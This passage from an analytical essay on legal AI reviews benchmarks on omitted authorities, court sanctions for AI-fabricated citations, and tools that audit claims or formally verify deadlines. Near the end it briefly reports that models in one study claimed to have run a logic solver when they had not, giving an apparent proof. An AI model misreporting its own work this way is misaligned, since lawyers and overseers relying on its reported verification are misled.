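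When the correct holding was missing, the six generative models still chose an incorrect one in 37.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 85.6% (GPT-4o-mini) of items. For one passage about a remedy that would have suited the appellant better in hindsight, all six models chose the substitute.

The situation is much the same when a research tool's search misses the controlling case but returns several similar ones. If the model picks the closest, the reader gets a real case on the right subject, but not the controlling one. However, Demir mostly tested small, cheap models with little or no reasoning, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

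More cautious models can reject correct holdings. Demir also tested four models that return a probability for each option and write no text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30.1% of the items without a correct one, but it also chose "none" in 26.2% of the items where the correct holding was available.

### Authorities left out

Every sentence and citation in an answer can be sound and its conclusion still wrong because the answer omits a case. This is harder to catch than an unsupported citation, which the reader can open and check. Williams cites a New York judge who sees "jurisdictional slippage", such as ignoring controlling decisions of the state's Appellate Division, as a major problem in AI-generated filings.

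Williams's view that only redoing the research can reveal a missing authority is slightly too strong, because a specialist may remember the missing case and a cited source sometimes mentions it. But if the reader doesn't know the case and no cited source mentions it, nothing in the answer or its sources points to it.

The argument that a checkable error is safer than an uncheckable truth fails for omissions. It depends on the reader being able to find the mistake by checking the answer, but checking an answer that omits something reveals no error.

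The effect on the two hypothetical tools is large. Tool B needed a detection rate of about 67% to be as safe as Tool A. Suppose that reviewers still catch 80% of the errors in B's text but none of its omissions, and let s be the share of B's errors that are omissions. The tools are equally safe when

0.80 × (1 − s) = 2/3, so s = 1/6.

Tool A is safer if more than one in six of Tool B's errors are omissions. Omissions don't lower Tool A's detection rate, because its reviewers catch errors by redoing the research, which reveals a missing case as easily as a false statement.

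Nobody has measured that share for a commercial tool, but it is probably above one in six for difficult research. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from the first half of 2026 on 413 questions about American law. Practising lawyers wrote the questions and the criteria for a correct answer. An answer passed only if it met every criterion and its citations were valid. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of questions, and the average across models was 27.2%.

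Only about 6% of the failed runs, or 4.3% of all runs, met every criterion but failed because of their sources. The other failed runs omitted or misstated something the lawyers considered necessary, such as a statute, a controlling case or the central conclusion. The published figures don't separate omissions from misstatements, so the share of omissions can't be calculated from them.

One of the questions concerns a Virginia company that leased two refrigerated trailers. The compressors failed, the manufacturer went bankrupt, and the company wants to know if it can stop paying the finance company that owns the trailers. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight valid authorities but missed one of the 12 criteria, so a lawyer could check every source and still have an incomplete answer. Kimi K2.6 met all 12 criteria but cited nothing, so a lawyer would have to do the research before using its answer.

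Finding out what an answer lacks also takes a lot of work. Williams contrasts legal research with eDiscovery, in which software sorts the documents in a lawsuit by relevance. That collection is fixed, so lawyers can review a sample and estimate how many relevant documents the software missed. A new legal question has no such collection until someone has researched it. Drozdov and colleagues needed about four hours of lawyers' time to build each question in their benchmark.

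Language models may be worse at noticing omissions than other errors. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) deleted a fact from some medical notes and added or altered one in others, then asked language models to grade the notes against the transcript of the consultation. They measured how well each model ranked the flawed note below the intact version, with 0.5 equal to chance. The scores were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for deleted ones.

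Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound notes. Legal omissions are likely to be harder to detect, because a legal checker has no transcript that contains everything the answer should cover.

People may not share this weakness in catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. Physicians know what a note should contain, and an experienced appellate lawyer similarly knows what an answer should say about deadlines, but a self-represented litigant usually doesn't.

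Good citations may make omissions more harmful by discouraging further research. A lawyer who receives a bare conclusion has to look for authority and may find an exception the answer omitted. Eight valid citations would give that lawyer less reason to look. This effect is plausible but unproven, because Li and Aral's experiment on links and trust didn't measure whether people stopped searching.

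### Questions without a settled answer

Sometimes a legal question has no right answer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. They treat such a split as a sign that competent experts can disagree, so there is no reference answer to grade the tool against.

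In one experiment, four AI models wrote arguments for each side and 20 model configurations acted as the judge. The more persuasive advocate in each pairing won about 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge, compared with the 50% expected if the quality of the arguments made no difference. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. Some of this effect is desirable, since a judge should respond to good arguments. But it also means that two opposing lawyers who each give a tool their own draft could both receive a well-supported answer in their favour.

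When the law is unsettled, an answer can describe it correctly without predicting who will win. Taranukhin and Shwartz label a claim "unsettled" when valid authorities conflict or none controls. They would reward a model for reporting the conflict and penalise it for presenting one side as settled law. A losing argument can still be fully warranted if it describes current law accurately, presents any proposed extension of that law as an argument and discloses contrary authority.

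Verifiability is especially valuable when nobody can check the outcome, because a reader can still check the support for each side. But the reader has to see both sides. A one-sided answer can have flawless citations and still omit the law that supports the other side.

An answer with a real source may also be more persuasive than its reasoning justifies. The article *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that models can produce "persuasive, law-like rhetoric" without doing the work of legal reasoning.

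How the tool found a rule matters little if that rule settles the question. The reader has more reason to ask whether the tool weighed both sides or picked one and looked for support when the question is unsettled.

The benchmarks provide little evidence about this kind of work. Drozdov and colleagues excluded questions without an objective answer. Even among the remaining questions, the models passed only 20.4% of those that required reconciling multiple or conflicting authorities, compared with 29.9% of the others. A tool's stated confidence is unlikely to show the reader that a question is hard. The chatbots John and colleagues tested were less accurate on cases under modern statutes, but their average stated confidence on those cases stayed between 8.8 and 9.4 out of 10.

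### How far a stricter test helps

A defender of groundedness can reply that these failures only show that checking whether a source exists and is relevant is too weak a test. Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest attaching a "warrant card" to each answer. The card would list the answer's consequential claims, the exact location of the support for each, the status and date of every source, and any assumptions. To deal with omissions, a tool would also disclose the limits of its search. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, similarly separates whether claims are supported from whether information is missing.

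The reply works well for misattributed, outdated and foreign authorities, because a lawyer can check for each of these with the cited page and a database that tracks later decisions. Even a source that doesn't apply gives the reader somewhere to start, as Rule 4(a)(1)(A) did.

A quick check works less well for establishing that the authority applies. Confirming that a general rule governs a client's case means ruling out the alternatives. On settled law, a claim that passes the full test will almost always be correct, but the test is no longer quick.

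Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that building a narrow benchmark would take 30 to 60 minutes of expert time per prompt, with three short answers per prompt. That is 10 to 20 minutes for each answer of a few sentences, compared with the ten minutes assumed for a whole answer from Tool B.

Disclosing what a tool searched helps lawyers spot omissions but doesn't correct them. If a tool reports that it searched only federal decisions, the lawyer knows to check state law but not what it says. For routine work, a firm can also list the points every answer must cover. For an appeal deadline, the list would include whether a government agency is a party and whether anyone filed a motion after the judgment. A reviewer can then look for each point, much as the better graders did with the medical notes. For a novel question, nobody can write a complete list until they have done the research.

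## How do courts treat a sound argument that rests on a false citation?

An argument can also be sound when its citation is false. The High Court of Justice in London considered such an argument in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Frederick Ayinde was homeless and had severe kidney disease and high blood pressure. His doctors had told Haringey council that he urgently needed a home, but the council decided that he was not a priority. He slept on park benches and had a heart attack in July 2024.

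Ayinde's barrister asked the court to review the council's conduct, arguing in part that the council had failed to consider the medical evidence. She cited *Ibrahim v Waltham Forest* and wrote that the High Court had quashed another council's decision in that case for the same failure. That case and four others cited in the document do not exist.

Mr Justice Ritchie thought the submission itself was "wholly logical, reasonable and fair in law". He wrote: "The ground was potentially good. Why put a fake case in?"

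The barrister also misstated the law in one ground, writing that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 required the council to house Ayinde while it reviewed its decision. The section says only that a council "may" do so. She supported this ground with another non-existent case, *El Gendi v Camden*, and the reference number she gave for it belongs to a dispute about a charity's business rates.

The council's lawyers couldn't find the cases and asked for copies. Ayinde's side replied that the mistakes were "cosmetic errors" and complained that the council had not refuted the underlying legal points. Ritchie called this description "grossly unprofessional". He made a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers pay costs caused by their own improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct. The barrister and the law centre that instructed her each had to pay £2,000. He also cut the costs the council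 owed Ayinde's side from £13,500 to £6,500.

Ayinde himself kept the accommodation the council had provided after an earlier court order. The judge could recognise that the argument was good without the fake case, but did not give the lawyers credit for making it.

### The mislabelled tin

Ritchie's findings led to a second hearing, where two judges had to decide whether to take further action. The barrister argued that the legal principles were sound and that other authorities supported them. Her side compared the citations to a wrong label on a tin that contains the right product. In the High Court of Justice's second *Ayinde* judgment (2025), the judges replied that this "entirely misses the point".

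The comparison with tins failed because at least one of the false citations did not stand in for a real case on the same point. The barrister had said that *El Gendi* was a mistaken reference to a real case, *Kelly v Birmingham*. She later accepted that *Kelly* concerned section 188(1), which does require a council to provide housing, and not section 188(3). She had not checked her claim that real authority existed.

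A lawyer who cites a case claims both that the law is as stated and that a particular court has said so. The second claim is a statement of fact, and it is false if the case doesn't exist, even if the lawyer has stated the law correctly. In *Zhang v Chen*, a 2024 Canadian decision that the English judges quoted, the judge said that citing fake cases is "tantamount to making a false statement to the court".

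The barrister denied using AI tools for her research, though she said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising. The judges thought she had either included fake citations deliberately or lied about not using AI. Either would be contempt of court. They did not start contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and her supervisors might also have been at fault, but they referred her to her regulator.

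Their judgment also describes *Bandla v Solicitors Regulation Authority*, in which a former solicitor appealed against losing his right to practise. He cited 25 non-existent cases and claimed that the points he cited them for were sound. The judge struck out his grounds of appeal as an abuse of process, so he lost the chance to have his arguments heard. Ayinde's good argument, by contrast, had survived his barrister's false citations.

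### The American cases

American judges had heard similar excuses since *Mata v. Avianca*, which NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026) calls the seminal case on hallucinated citations. When the judge in *Mata* ordered copies of the cases, the lawyer filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty and held that a fake opinion is neither "existing law" nor a ground for changing it. He added that fake cases also harm the client, who may be deprived of arguments based on real ones.

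The California Court of Appeal quoted *Mata* in *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), an employment dispute. The plaintiff's lawyer drafted the briefs, had ChatGPT "enhance" them and checked the result for errors with other AI tools, but he didn't read the final versions. Of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, 21 were fabricated, although most of the cases were real.

One of the quotations that the AI fabricated supported an argument for which the plaintiff had no real authority. The trial court had rejected the defendants' first motion for summary judgment (a request to decide the case without a trial) because they had filed it too late, and then granted a second one. The plaintiff argued that a statute barred the second motion. Her brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* as saying that the bar applies "even when the prior motion was denied on procedural grounds". *Schimmel* doesn't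 mention summary judgment, and in *Le Francois v. Goel* the California Supreme Court held that the statute doesn't limit a court's power to reconsider its own rulings.

The lawyer argued that his authorities "remain sound regardless of citation format irregularities", but the judges disagreed. They could have dismissed his client's appeal because of the fabrications. They considered her arguments anyway, since she apparently hadn't known about the fabrications and her opponents had already responded, and ruled against her on the merits.

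The court fined the lawyer $10,000 but didn't make him pay the other side's legal fees. According to McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State’s First Published Opinion* (2025), this was partly because the opposing lawyers hadn't told the court about the fake citations. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty* concludes from this that lawyers should check their opponents' citations. The ruling gives them a financial reason to check, but it doesn't go as far as that headline, because the court didn't discipline anyone for failing to. Another California panel did award fees in August 2026, when it ordered a couple who had represented themselves to pay their opponents' fees, as California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026) reports.

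### Ninety per cent accurate

In *Deutsche Bank National Trust Company v LeTennier* (2026), New York's Appellate Division considered a homeowner's repeated attempts to undo a foreclosure. His side cited at least 23 fabricated cases across five filings, more than half of them after the bank had pointed out the problem. At the hearing, his lawyer estimated that 90% of his citations were accurate. The judges said that accuracy rate would be "simply unacceptable" even if the estimate were true.

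If a legal AI got 90 per cent of its citations right, which would be a respectable score on most legal AI benchmarks, a brief with 30 citations would contain three bad ones. The judge wouldn't know which three, and would have to check all 30 before relying on any of them.

The court said that lawyers may face sanctions even if their fake citations "stand for accurate legal principles". It fined the lawyer $5,000. New York Appellate Digest (2026) reports that the court also fined the lawyer and the client $2,500 each because the appeal itself was baseless. The homeowner had also cited a real case, *Wells Fargo v. Erobobo*, for the opposite of what it decided, and checking only that his cases existed would not have caught that error.

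The arguments in *Noland* and *LeTennier* were bad, so neither court had to decide how to treat a good argument supported by a false citation. The judge in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a June 2026 decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, came closer to deciding that. A lawyer was suing the city over unpaid fees, and both sides filed briefs with invented cases. The city's lead lawyer was the partner who had ignored her firm's written policy on checking AI output. The judge also found that she knew the firm's research software wasn't designed to cover Mississippi law.

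She insisted that she had stated the law correctly. The judge considered this irrelevant, so she didn't examine whether it was true. The judge quoted *Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 Alabama decision whose judge had called the existence of real supporting cases "a stroke of pure luck". The Alabama judge added that leniency would make unverified AI more tempting to lawyers who are "already confident in their legal conclusion".

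The point about incentives is more persuasive than the point about luck, because a lawyer who feels sure of the law is the most likely to skip checking the citation. A correct statement of law isn't always luck, since an experienced lawyer may know the rule and use AI only to find a case for it. But the judge can't distinguish this lawyer from a lucky one without doing the research.

The judge removed all four lawyers from the case, including two local lawyers who had signed the briefs without reading them. She fined them between $1,000 and $3,500 each and barred the two who had used AI from appearing in her district for two years. Both clients had 60 days to find new lawyers, and the trial planned for March had already been cancelled. Unlike in *Ayinde*, the clients suffered considerably from their lawyers' mistakes.

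Five days earlier, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the Ninth Circuit had suspended two immigration lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche*, in an order that binds lower courts in its territory.

### A winner without a brief

National Mortgage Professional's *AI Errors Leave Mortgage Trustee Without Brief In Foreclosure Appeal* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the District of Columbia Court of Appeals struck out a brief filed for Deutsche Bank National Trust Company, a trustee defending a foreclosure judgment it had already won. The trustee's outside lawyers had cited four non-existent decisions that they found through Google's AI search tool. Deutsche Bank had itself faced an opponent's fake citations in *LeTennier*.

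A party that defends a judgment on appeal starts with an advantage, because one court has already agreed with it. The trustee had this advantage, but it didn't excuse the false support for the trustee's position. The appeals court may still uphold the judgment, but it will have to do so without the trustee's written argument.

Being honest about a false citation afterwards seems to help lawyers more than being right about the law. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) cites an Oregon case as showing that a forthright firm can avoid sanctions. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but sanctioned only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. However, the judge in *Withers* fined and removed the two local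 lawyers even though they also took responsibility.

### The duties behind the rulings

Nearly every state has adopted some form of the American Bar Association's (ABA) model rules of conduct. These conduct rules and the main court rules cover different mistakes.

| Rule | What it requires | What it covers best |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11(b)(2) | After reasonable inquiry, the signer certifies that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims. | Claims that the signer didn't research |
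| Model Rule 3.3(a)(1) | A lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of law or fact to a court, and must correct earlier ones. | False citations that the lawyer knows about |
| Model Rule 3.3(a)(2) | A lawyer must disclose controlling authority that they know is directly against their client, if the other side hasn't. | Deliberate omissions |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 (2024) | A lawyer must understand an AI tool's limits and check its output as far as the tool and task require. | Careless use of AI in general |
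| New York's Part 161 model rule (June 2026) | Where a judge adopts it, anyone who uses AI for a filing must review the filing and ensure that it contains nothing fabricated. | Invented cases and statutes |

Rule 11 may have a loophole, because its literal wording requires existing law to support the claim but doesn't require the cited case to exist. The city's lawyer in *Withers* first argued that she hadn't broken the rule because her legal claims were correct, but she gave up that position at the hearing. The better answer is that the rule also requires a reasonable inquiry. Someone who cites a case that doesn't exist clearly hasn't read it, so the inquiry was inadequate even if the conclusion was right. Judges assess the inquiry objectively, as of the moment of signing, and good faith is not a defence.

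Model Rule 3.3 depends more on what the lawyer knows. A lawyer who unwittingly files a fake case may not break Rule 3.3(a)(1) at first, but does so if they learn the case is fake and leave it in. This helps explain why the fake cases submitted after the warning troubled the New York judges most.

The duty to disclose adverse authority has the same limit. If an AI tool misses a controlling case and the lawyer never hears of it, the lawyer doesn't breach Rule 3.3(a)(2). English solicitors have a similar duty, also limited to the relevant law they are aware of. These rules do little about the omissions that are hardest to find, although missing an obvious case may still breach the duties of competence and reasonable inquiry.

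Opinion 512 and the court decisions differ on how much a lawyer must check. As Williams explains, the ABA lets lawyers check less if earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on" a tool's results. But the judges in *Noland* said that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer hasn't "personally read and verified". A lawyer can follow both by applying the ABA's flexibility to internal work and the stricter standard to anything submitted to a court.

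### A good case that loses

These rules allow lawyers to make arguments that lose. Rule 11 expressly permits serious arguments for changing the law, and English lawyers may put forward any claim that is "properly arguable". In most disputes that reach judgment, at least one side's argument fails. If courts punished lawyers for losing, few would have argued, before *MacPherson v. Buick* was decided, that a manufacturer owed a duty to a customer it had no contract with.

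Lawyers may not invent support for an argument, even one that would win, though they may make a supported argument that loses. This fits the view that support matters at least as much as correctness. An opponent and a judge can test a real case, however weak, and the judge can reject it for reasons that everyone can follow. If the case is invented, they first have to spend time finding out that it doesn't exist.

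A lawyer may draw a wrong conclusion from a real case only if the conclusion is arguable and the lawyer has described the case accurately. The lawyer may argue that the case should apply to new facts, but may not claim that it decided something it didn't, as the homeowner in *LeTennier* did with *Erobobo*.

### Wrong advice to a client

When legal advice never reaches a court, a client who sues the lawyer for negligence generally has to show that the lawyer fell short of reasonable professional care and that this caused a loss. In such a claim, the quality of the citation matters much less than what happened after the client followed the advice.

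Suppose the litigant who lost against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks about an appeal on the fortieth day, and one lawyer says that the deadline was 30 days, citing Rule 4(a)(1)(A). The client gives up and loses the chance to appeal. No judge will sanction the lawyer, because nothing was filed. If the client sues for malpractice, the genuine citation is a poor defence, since a competent lawyer would have read the exception in the next paragraph of the rule. But the client would usually also have to prove that the appeal would have succeeded.

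Another lawyer correctly tells a client that the deadline to appeal is 60 days but cites an invented case, *Tolliver*. The client appeals in time, loses nothing and so has no negligence claim. But if the lawyer cites *Tolliver* in a brief, sanctions are likely. The invented citation is therefore the less serious of the two mistakes under negligence law but the more serious under the law on sanctions.

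In negligence claims, courts also consider how well a lawyer researched the question, not just whether the answer was correct. In *Smith v. Lewis* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a $100,000 award against a divorce lawyer who had failed to claim his client's share of her husband's retirement benefits. The court accepted that lawyers needn't be right about unsettled law, but they have to do enough research to make an informed decision, and this lawyer hadn't. Careful research can therefore protect a lawyer whose answer turns out to be wrong, but genuine citations probably won't protect one who omits the decisive rule. The court later overruled the decision on a separate point about pensions.

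There has been less litigation over AI itself. The English Bar Council warned in 2024 guidance that barristers may face negligence claims for careless use of AI, and the High Court of Justice quoted that guidance in its second *Ayinde* judgment. A small Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), may still be relevant although it didn't involve a lawyer. The airline's chatbot told a grieving customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, but linked to the airline's policy, which didn't allow this. The airline argued that the customer could have followed the link. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have to check one part of the website against another, and awarded him about C$650 in damages.

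The company in *Moffatt* was liable even though the wrong answer was very easy to check. A legal tool's provider might have a stronger defence against a lawyer, who has a professional duty to check, than against a member of the public who doesn't know to check.

### Mistakes in judges' own orders

Judges also use AI. Williams cites a survey in which more than 60% of the 112 federal judges who responded used at least one AI tool, and 30% used AI for legal research. In New York, judges may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment, and they should verify its output.

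In July 2025, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out quotations that weren't in the cited decisions. The same month, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes. Both later told the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee that members of their staff had used AI and the drafts had gone out without the usual review. Rule 11 doesn't apply to judges' opinions, so the usual remedies are correction, withdrawal or appeal.

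Judges can also adopt a lawyer's fabrications. American trial judges often ask one side to draft an order for them to sign. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed an order, apparently drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two non-existent cases. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals set the order aside, called for a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500.

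That outcome is a little hard to reconcile with how courts normally treat judges' mistakes. American appeals courts will generally uphold a correct judgment even if the trial judge gave the wrong reason for it. The lawyer in *Withers* wanted the same allowance and didn't get it. Part of the difference is that an appeals court has to find the right reason itself before it upholds the judgment, whereas a lawyer who cites a fake case leaves that work to someone else.

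A false citation in a court order is more dangerous than one in a brief. A judge can disregard a brief, but the parties have to obey an order until a court changes it. The order is also a genuine document, so a later search may return it as authority. Software that confirms a citation by finding it in another opinion, as the GPT-5 agent in Liu and colleagues' test sometimes did, would then accept the false citation.

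## Can legal AI be built so that its mistakes are easy to find?

Looking up a case name won't expose a fake case that a judge has already repeated in an order, or a real case that doesn't support the sentence citing it. Several researchers have tried to build better checks into the tool itself, so that each answer comes with some evidence of which parts to doubt. Their best reported scores often measure something narrower than they appear to.

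### Auditing each claim

GANDR, the system built by Qian and colleagues, uses one language model in two roles. A "Drafter" writes the answer and a "Critic" audits it. The Critic doesn't receive the Drafter's reasoning, because that might bias the audit. The system works as follows:

1. A keyword search retrieves the eight passages that best match the question.
2. The Drafter writes five labelled blocks: conclusion, rule, explanation, application, and the conclusion again. It has to attach a passage's identifier to each claim in the explanation and application.
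3. A simple program checks that the five blocks are present and in order.
4. The Critic splits the explanation and application into single claims, compares each with the passage it cites, and labels it supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited.
5. If the blocks are in order, the system delivers the answer with the Critic's labels. If not, the Drafter tries again, and after three failed rounds the system marks the answer as failed.

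Qian and colleagues tested GANDR on 185 questions from LegalBench and a related collection of contract questions. They compared it with five other systems built on the same open model, Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade-2. In the last column, an answer counts only if it reaches the right conclusion and every citation matches a retrieved passage.

| System | Right conclusion | Right conclusion and matching citations |
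|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 57.3% | 38.4% |
| Five-block prompt with a self-check | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Plain prompt with better search | 60.5% | 43.2% |
| Researcher and writer agents | 58.4% | 21.6% |
| Draft, self-review and rewrite | 51.4% | 21.6% |
| GANDR | 71.9% | 70.8% |

Adding more AI steps without an audit made the citations worse. The researcher agent invented labels for legal doctrines, and the writer agent then cited them. Some other failures were only formatting errors, such as the wrong brackets. The last column doesn't measure whether a passage supports the claim attached to it, so a citation to a retrieved passage would pass even if the passage didn't support the claim.

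The audit didn't produce GANDR's lead either. The system delivered its first draft in 912 of 925 runs, and rewriting never turned a failed draft into a passing one. The lead probably comes from the Drafter's prompt and the rule for accepting drafts. It shrinks with stronger models, and with GPT-5.4 it is 3.2 percentage points over the five-block prompt.

The audit's value therefore depends on whether its labels help a reader find mistakes. Two law-trained collaborators judged 148 claims without seeing the labels. On the 131 claims where they agreed with each other, the Critic had flagged 88% of the faulty ones, well above the 67% detection rate that Tool B needs, and 80% of its flags were right.

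However, the researchers picked equal numbers of claims for each of the four labels, so the Critic had flagged about three-quarters of the sample. The published rates imply that the annotators found fault with about 11 of the 35 claims it had labelled as supported. If the Critic labels 80% of claims as supported in ordinary use, then at the same error rates it would catch only about 39% of the faulty claims.

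In one example, GANDR was asked whether a marketing contract deals with ownership of intellectual property. It answered that the contract doesn't, and cited a clause about revenue sharing. The Critic labelled this claim unsupported, and the system delivered the answer with that warning. The reader knows which sentence to doubt, but has to read the whole contract to confirm that it doesn't deal with ownership.

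With GPT-5.4, GANDR cost about $10.30 for the 185 questions, compared with $3.10 for the five-block prompt. Each GANDR answer therefore cost less than six cents, which is trivial next to the cost of a lawyer's time. A more serious limitation is that the Critic reads only the retrieved passages, so it can't detect an authority that the search missed.

### Looking up cases in a graph

GANDR delivers an answer even when its audit finds a problem. *Falkor-IRAC* (Bose, 2026) proposes a system for Indian law that can block an answer that fails its checks. The system stores judgments in a graph, a database whose labelled links show when one case cites, overrules or conflicts with another. A language model writes an answer from cases in the graph. A separate program then looks up each cited case, checks whether a later case overrules it, and checks that any cited statute is still in force. If a citation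 fails, the model can revise the answer up to twice before the system declines to answer.

The reported citation accuracy of 100% comes from a single answer. Bose ran ten questions against a graph of 51 Supreme Court judgments, using a small model on an ordinary computer. Seven questions hit the five-minute time limit, two ended without a usable answer, and one produced an answer that cited two cases, both of which were in the graph. In a separate test, the program accepted eight real cases from the graph and rejected two invented ones.

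Rejecting the invented cases was easy, because the program rejects every case outside the 51 judgments, including nearly all of India's real case law. Bose acknowledges that "VALID" means only that the cited cases are in the graph and that the graph shows no problem with them. The program also doesn't check whether a cited case supports the sentence that cites it.

In the paper's worked example, a person whose bail application has failed asks whether they can apply again. The system's answer relies on section 439 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, and the program marks it valid with a confidence of 1.0 because the graph lists that section as current. India replaced the code in July 2024, although the old one can still govern cases that were already under way. In a newer case, the program would mark the answer as valid even though it relies on a repealed provision.

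The system's handling of disagreement between courts is more promising. If two cited cases conflict and no larger panel of judges has resolved the conflict, the system reports both. This would address the one-sided answers that other tools can give on unsettled questions, but Bose hasn't yet measured how well it works.

### Proving that a deadline is right

*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes giving part of the work to a program that doesn't use a language model. A language model first translates a legal rule into a formal language, in which every statement has one exact meaning. A small conventional program, the checker, then accepts or rejects the translation. If the checker accepts it, the computer works out the result and a language model explains it. Mathematicians already divide work this way, with a model proposing proof steps and software checking them.

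Their simplest example is the German Civil Code's method for calculating deadlines. Suppose a letter arrives on Friday 29 January 2027 and gives its recipient one month to respond.

1. The day of arrival doesn't count, so the period starts on 30 January.
2. A period of months ends on the day with the same number as the day of arrival, which would be 29 February.
3. There is no 29 February in 2027, so the period ends on the last day of the month, 28 February.
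4. That is a Sunday, so the deadline moves to the next working day, Monday 1 March.

The checker can also prove that a property holds for every possible date. For example, it can use a program called a solver to look for a case in which the deadline falls before the letter arrives. If the solver proves that no such case exists, nobody needs to test dates one by one.

Heydari and Leowald build on Catala, a programming language designed for statutes, which often state a general rule and then list exceptions. In Catala, the appeal deadline in Rule 4(a)(1) would be "30 days, unless the United States or one of its agencies is a party, in which case 60". If an exception applies, the program has to use it. If two exceptions apply, it reports a conflict, and if nothing covers the facts, it reports a gap. A program that contains all of Rule 4(a)(1) couldn't return "30 days" once someone has entered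 that the opponent is a federal agency.

This would be useful even if it worked only for deadlines. Heydari and Leowald cite a 2019 figure from Oregon's Professional Liability Fund that attributes 28% of malpractice claims to missed deadlines.

### Errors in the translation

The checker proves that a result follows from the translated rule, but the translation may be wrong. If the model omits the exception for government agencies from the appeal rule, the program will still be consistent and the checker will still certify "30 days". Heydari and Leowald call this the specification gap.

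Their own summary of the German rule shows how easily such an error can arise. It says that a period ends on the day corresponding to "the day preceding the trigger", which is a day too early if the trigger is the arrival of a letter. For a letter that arrives on Tuesday 9 March 2027, the code gives Friday 9 April, but a program that followed the summary literally would give Thursday 8 April. The program would still pass the check, because 8 April falls after the letter's arrival. It would even give the right answer for a letter that arrives on 29 January, because the weekend and the short month hide the error.

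*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes attempts to turn short legal statements into code with a language model. In one attempt the model invented a function, which was easy to notice because the code didn't run. In three of the four main attempts, the code ran and looked plausible but contained errors that came to light only while the paper was being prepared. *Law And Order* (2026), which is about tax law, likewise warns that a program that runs may encode a different rule from the statute. Heydari and Leowald rely partly on a study in which 88.8% of GPT-4.1's Catala translations of French tax law had valid syntax, but valid syntax doesn't show that the rule is right.

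One way to look for these errors is to translate the formal rule back into English. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, had models turn Texas statutes into formal rules, turn those back into English and then formalise the English again. A program checked whether the two formal versions were equivalent. Rules that failed showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as those that passed. However, if the first formal version is wrong and the model describes it accurately in English, the second will contain the same error and the rule will pass, so someone still has to compare the English version with the statute.

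Legal language also leaves out assumptions that a formal proof needs. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) examines confidentiality agreements, one of which said that the recipient may use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. A lawyer would probably conclude that the recipient can't use it for purposes outside the agreement. In strict logic this doesn't follow, because the clause doesn't say that the agreement states the purpose. When the researchers relabelled existing data by this stricter standard, 71 conclusions originally labelled as following from the contract no longer qualified.

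When Wang and colleagues asked five models to translate contract text into logic and then classify it by running a solver, all five sometimes reported a classification without running the logic. Their answers disagreed with the real solver's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate this way (83.0%) than when the researchers ran the solver themselves (74.5%), but a reader couldn't trust its apparent proof. A tool that offers formal verification should run the solver outside the language model and keep a record of the result.

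### Words like "reasonable"

If a contract requires notice "within a reasonable time", a computer can't calculate the deadline until someone decides how long is reasonable. Heydari and Leowald would let a language model make that judgment and give its reasons. The checker would confirm only that the model had addressed the question and that the later steps followed from its answer.

One application covers the limits on Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce, where one test has five factors. The checker can guarantee that the analysis covers all five but not that it gets any of them right. Software can therefore catch a skipped factor, much as a firm's checklist catches omissions in routine work.

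Heydari and Leowald expect vague terms to become more certain as courts decide more cases. If a court has held that a moped counts as a vehicle in a park because it is fast and dangerous, the same reason covers a motor scooter. But precedent can also mislead, as in a dispute they mention over whether a dredge, a machine that digs underwater, was legally a vessel. A federal appeals court ruled that it wasn't, treating an earlier case about a construction platform as settling the question, but the Supreme Court disagreed in 2005. A checker that followed the appeals court's reasoning would have approved the answer that the Supreme Court rejected.

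Heydari and Leowald haven't yet tested their system against other legal AI. For now, the case for it is strongest in calculations with few vague terms, where an expert can check the translated rule once and many people can then reuse it.

### Declining to answer

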